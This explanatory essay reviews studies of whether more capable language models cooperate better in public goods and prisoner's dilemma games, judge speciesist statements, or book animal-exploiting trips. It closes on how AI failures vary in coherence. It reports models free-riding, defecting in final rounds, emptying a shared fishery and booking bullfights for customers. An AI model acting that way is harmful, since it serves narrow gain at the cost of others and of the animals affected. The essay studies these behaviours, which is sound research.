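AI developers already try to choose their systems' goals, and researchers have begun to test how the resulting systems treat others. Large language models suit these tests because researchers can vary capability while keeping the task the same. They can give a weak model and a strong one the same choice a hundred times each and count how often each cheats, whereas they can't make a person cleverer and repeat the same situation. Some models can also answer either immediately or after lengthy written reasoning, which is a little like giving the same person more time to think.

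It is hard to tell whether greater capability makes language models behave better, because developers train conduct along with capability. A model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions, to refuse some requests and, if it is a *reasoning model*, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. A new model usually differs from the last one in all these ways, so if it behaves better, its greater capability may have played no part.

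### Reasoning and the public goods game

Two studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes models more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game like the one Rand, Greene and Nowak had used to test whether deliberation makes people selfish. Each of the four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a shared pot, which returns only 50 of them to that player.

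GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, contributed 96 times out of 100 when it answered straight away, but only 33 times out of 100 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Since the model was the same, either the reasoning or the instruction to produce it caused the drop. The reasoning may have introduced a new goal. The instructions never told the model to earn as much as possible, but in one trial the last step it listed was to ensure its self-interest.

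Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models. The table shows how often each paid in, out of 100 trials.

| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on) | 99 | 93 |

Claude is the exception. It is also the closest comparison in the table because it is one model with reasoning turned off or on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 were trained differently. The developer also mattered, since Claude with reasoning contributed four times as often as DeepSeek's V3 without it.

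OpenAI's o1 also did badly for itself when the game lasted ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed theirs, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Unlike the Warwick students with higher test scores, o1 did not learn to cooperate in a repeated game. The researchers told the models that future interactions were uncertain, but not how many rounds there would be.

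In the other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a similar game for 15 rounds. In each round, a copy could give up to 20 tokens and could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The researchers counted giving five tokens or fewer as free-riding. Four ordinary models never did this, and gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 on average and free-rode 69 per cent of the time, while o1-preview free-rode 51 per cent of the time. People who had played the original version of the game gave 18.3.

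Another reasoning model, o3-mini, fits the pattern less well. Its average gift rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. Even the highest average was less than the ordinary models gave, and o3-mini rode free 30 per cent of the time at the highest setting but never at the middle one. The researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini's highest setting, so those figures are uncertain.

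Neither study gave the models a goal. A model trained on thousands of problems that each have one correct answer may treat the game as another such problem and choose whatever earns the most points. If so, the results show how these models interpreted an ambiguous task, and the models may have behaved differently if they had been given a clear goal.

### The models that emptied the lake

An older result suggests the opposite. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. In the fishery as used in *Social Priors* (2026), five agents start with 100 tons of fish. Each month for a year, they privately choose how much to catch, and they can discuss what to do next. The fish left in the lake double by the next month, up to 100 tons. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version without discussion,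 the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

If every agent takes 10 tons each month, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100 each time, and each agent lands 120 tons in the year. If every agent takes 15, only 25 tons remain, and they double to 50. When the agents try to take 15 each again, they empty the lake, and each ends the year with 25 tons.

Few of the models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that the smaller models especially overused the resource, despite good intentions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also cites a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues, whose agents managed shared resources better when they explicitly considered future consequences. The limitation view predicts all of these findings.

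The two games reward foresight differently, which helps explain the opposite results. An agent that empties the lake has nothing to catch next month, but the other game lasts a single round, so an agent that keeps its 100 points loses nothing later. As on Anna and Ben's lobster ground, foresight gives a selfish agent a reason to hold back only if taking more now would leave it with less later.

### Newer models in similar games

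Studies from 2026 make the link between reasoning and selfishness look weaker. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Anna and Ben's lobster ground, the models played ten rounds and knew that the tenth was the last. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated or competed. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

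| Line of small models | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

As both lines of models became more capable, one cooperated much less and the other much more. Turning on reasoning made almost no difference to how often models cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without reasoning differed by half a percentage point.

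Larger models from the same developer seemed to cooperate more. The bigger Claude models cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time, while Haiku, the small one, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. But the small models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the big ones faced only the fixed strategies. This difference may explain part of the gap, because cooperation depended heavily on the partner's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, but less than 5 per cent after its partner had defected.

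Models that are about equally good at reasoning behaved differently in the tenth and last round, when nobody could punish them for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a final round. Claude may have been trained to treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or it may not apply backward induction to such games, but we can't tell which from Affonso's data.

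Small changes to a game can also greatly affect how often a model cooperates, so the rate found in one study can't be treated as a fixed trait of the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but only about 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's. Li and Shirado's version had a single round and described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso's had ten rounds and labelled the choices with arbitrary letters.

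Recent reasoning models seem good at telling partners apart. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cooperated 91 per cent of the time with partners who played generously and 18 per cent with partners who played extortionately. They also cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 per cent with those who did not.

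Instructions affect a model's behaviour at least as much as its partners do. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to write strategies for playing in groups. In a public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time when the model was asked for something like a prosocial strategy and 8 per cent when it was asked for something like a selfish one, though it was equally capable in both cases.

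Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction earned more. When groups of four shared a resource such as a forest, they achieved 91 per cent of the possible gain over the worst outcome. Groups of 64 achieved 15 per cent because selfish strategies took over, even though no model had become cleverer or less cooperative. One user's restraint does little to preserve a resource shared by so many, so those who took more usually earned more and the rest copied them.

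### Judging statements about animals

Farm animals, unlike the players in these games, can't retaliate when they are treated badly. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models on SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use. In one, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket. The models judged separately whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, they classed 86 per cent as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong.

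The models could therefore identify speciesism without condemning it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with leather would not call this a failure, so the second score partly measures agreement with one side of a moral dispute. The score is still useful for comparing models, and it does not rise steadily with capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the statements. The share condemned by Gemini models fell by about 6 percentage points with each new version. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 8 points higher than its ordinary one, but OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had the second-lowest score.

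Custom explains the models' answers better. The models condemned 49 per cent of the statements about fur and 28 per cent of those about meat, and people in Western countries also object more to fur than to meat. When writing freely, the models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify the same harm to other animals.

Most participants in the experiments by Caviola and his colleagues prioritised humans over animals even when their mental capacities were equal. The models, by contrast, showed no preference between species in that case, and tended to favour an animal described as more capable than a human. Favouring more capable animals would not help most animals, and in direct choices the models were more likely than people to save one human over several animals.

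### Booking a bullfight

Answers to a questionnaire may not predict what a model does when it can act. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options were a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, so an agent choosing at random would avoid both five times in seven. Across all 13 scenarios, a random agent would avoid exploiting animals 65 per cent of the time.

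Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harmful bookings 64.7 per cent of the time, and the other nine models did worse than chance. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came last, at 19 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was tested in both studies on the treatment of animals. It recognised 98 per cent of the speciesist statements but avoided harmful bookings only about 37 per cent of the time.

The scenarios made this result likely, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best. The low scores still show that any concern the models have for animals seldom outweighs a customer's wishes. They do not show that models are worse than people, because a human travel agent might book the bullfight too, and nobody has yet tested that.

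The researchers also told the models that they worked for a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, without giving orders about particular trips. Every model then did better, by between 17 and 77 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had treated animals worse than GPT-4.1, one of the two oldest models, but treated them much better once it was told of the company's preference. Its score rose from 19 per cent to at least 88, while GPT-4.1's rose only from about 37 to 54.

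That is close to what the independence view predicts. Brazilek and colleagues accept that the gains may come partly from a general skill at following instructions. If so, a company that wanted to promote bullfights could use the same skill. Public opinion seems to matter too. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time, and they were generally more careful about activities whose public coverage focuses on animal welfare.

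### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

These studies mostly measure a model's average behavior. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model's failures vary across repeated attempts at the same task. A system that always pursues the same wrong goal, like the callous farm manager, poses a different danger from one that makes a different mistake each time.

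Suppose a skipper asks a model again and again how many tonnes of fish he can safely catch, and the right answer is 10. The model's *bias* is the distance between its average answer and 10. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance its *incoherence*. The table shows three imaginary models.

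| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 12 or 16, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| C | 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Model B's average answer is 14, so its bias is 4. Each answer is 2 away from that average, which gives a variance of 4, or a fifth of the total error.

Hägele and colleagues applied this idea to models from 2025, testing them on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also appeared within a single question, when a model reasoned for longer on some attempts than on others.

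Size had a less consistent effect. Within one model family, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest questions. In an artificial task where models imitated a program moving step by step towards a target, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

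Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Critics reply that the measure is weak evidence about harm. Incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while errors become smaller and rarer. Model C is completely incoherent, yet it is by far the safest of the three for the skipper to follow. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. Critics also argue that wrong answers to science questions usually come from a lack of ability, so they tell us little about what a model would pursue if it were more capable. Inconsistency can also be deliberate and useful, since a goalkeeper who always dives to the left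 is easy to beat.

These are strong objections to any claim that more capable models are safer because their errors are less consistent. The measure also misses harm that a model does while succeeding at its task. If the task is to please a customer who wants a spectacle, booking the bullfight every time doesn't count as an error. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They expect consistent error to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers have trained it towards a badly chosen goal, because the model will get better at reaching that goal.
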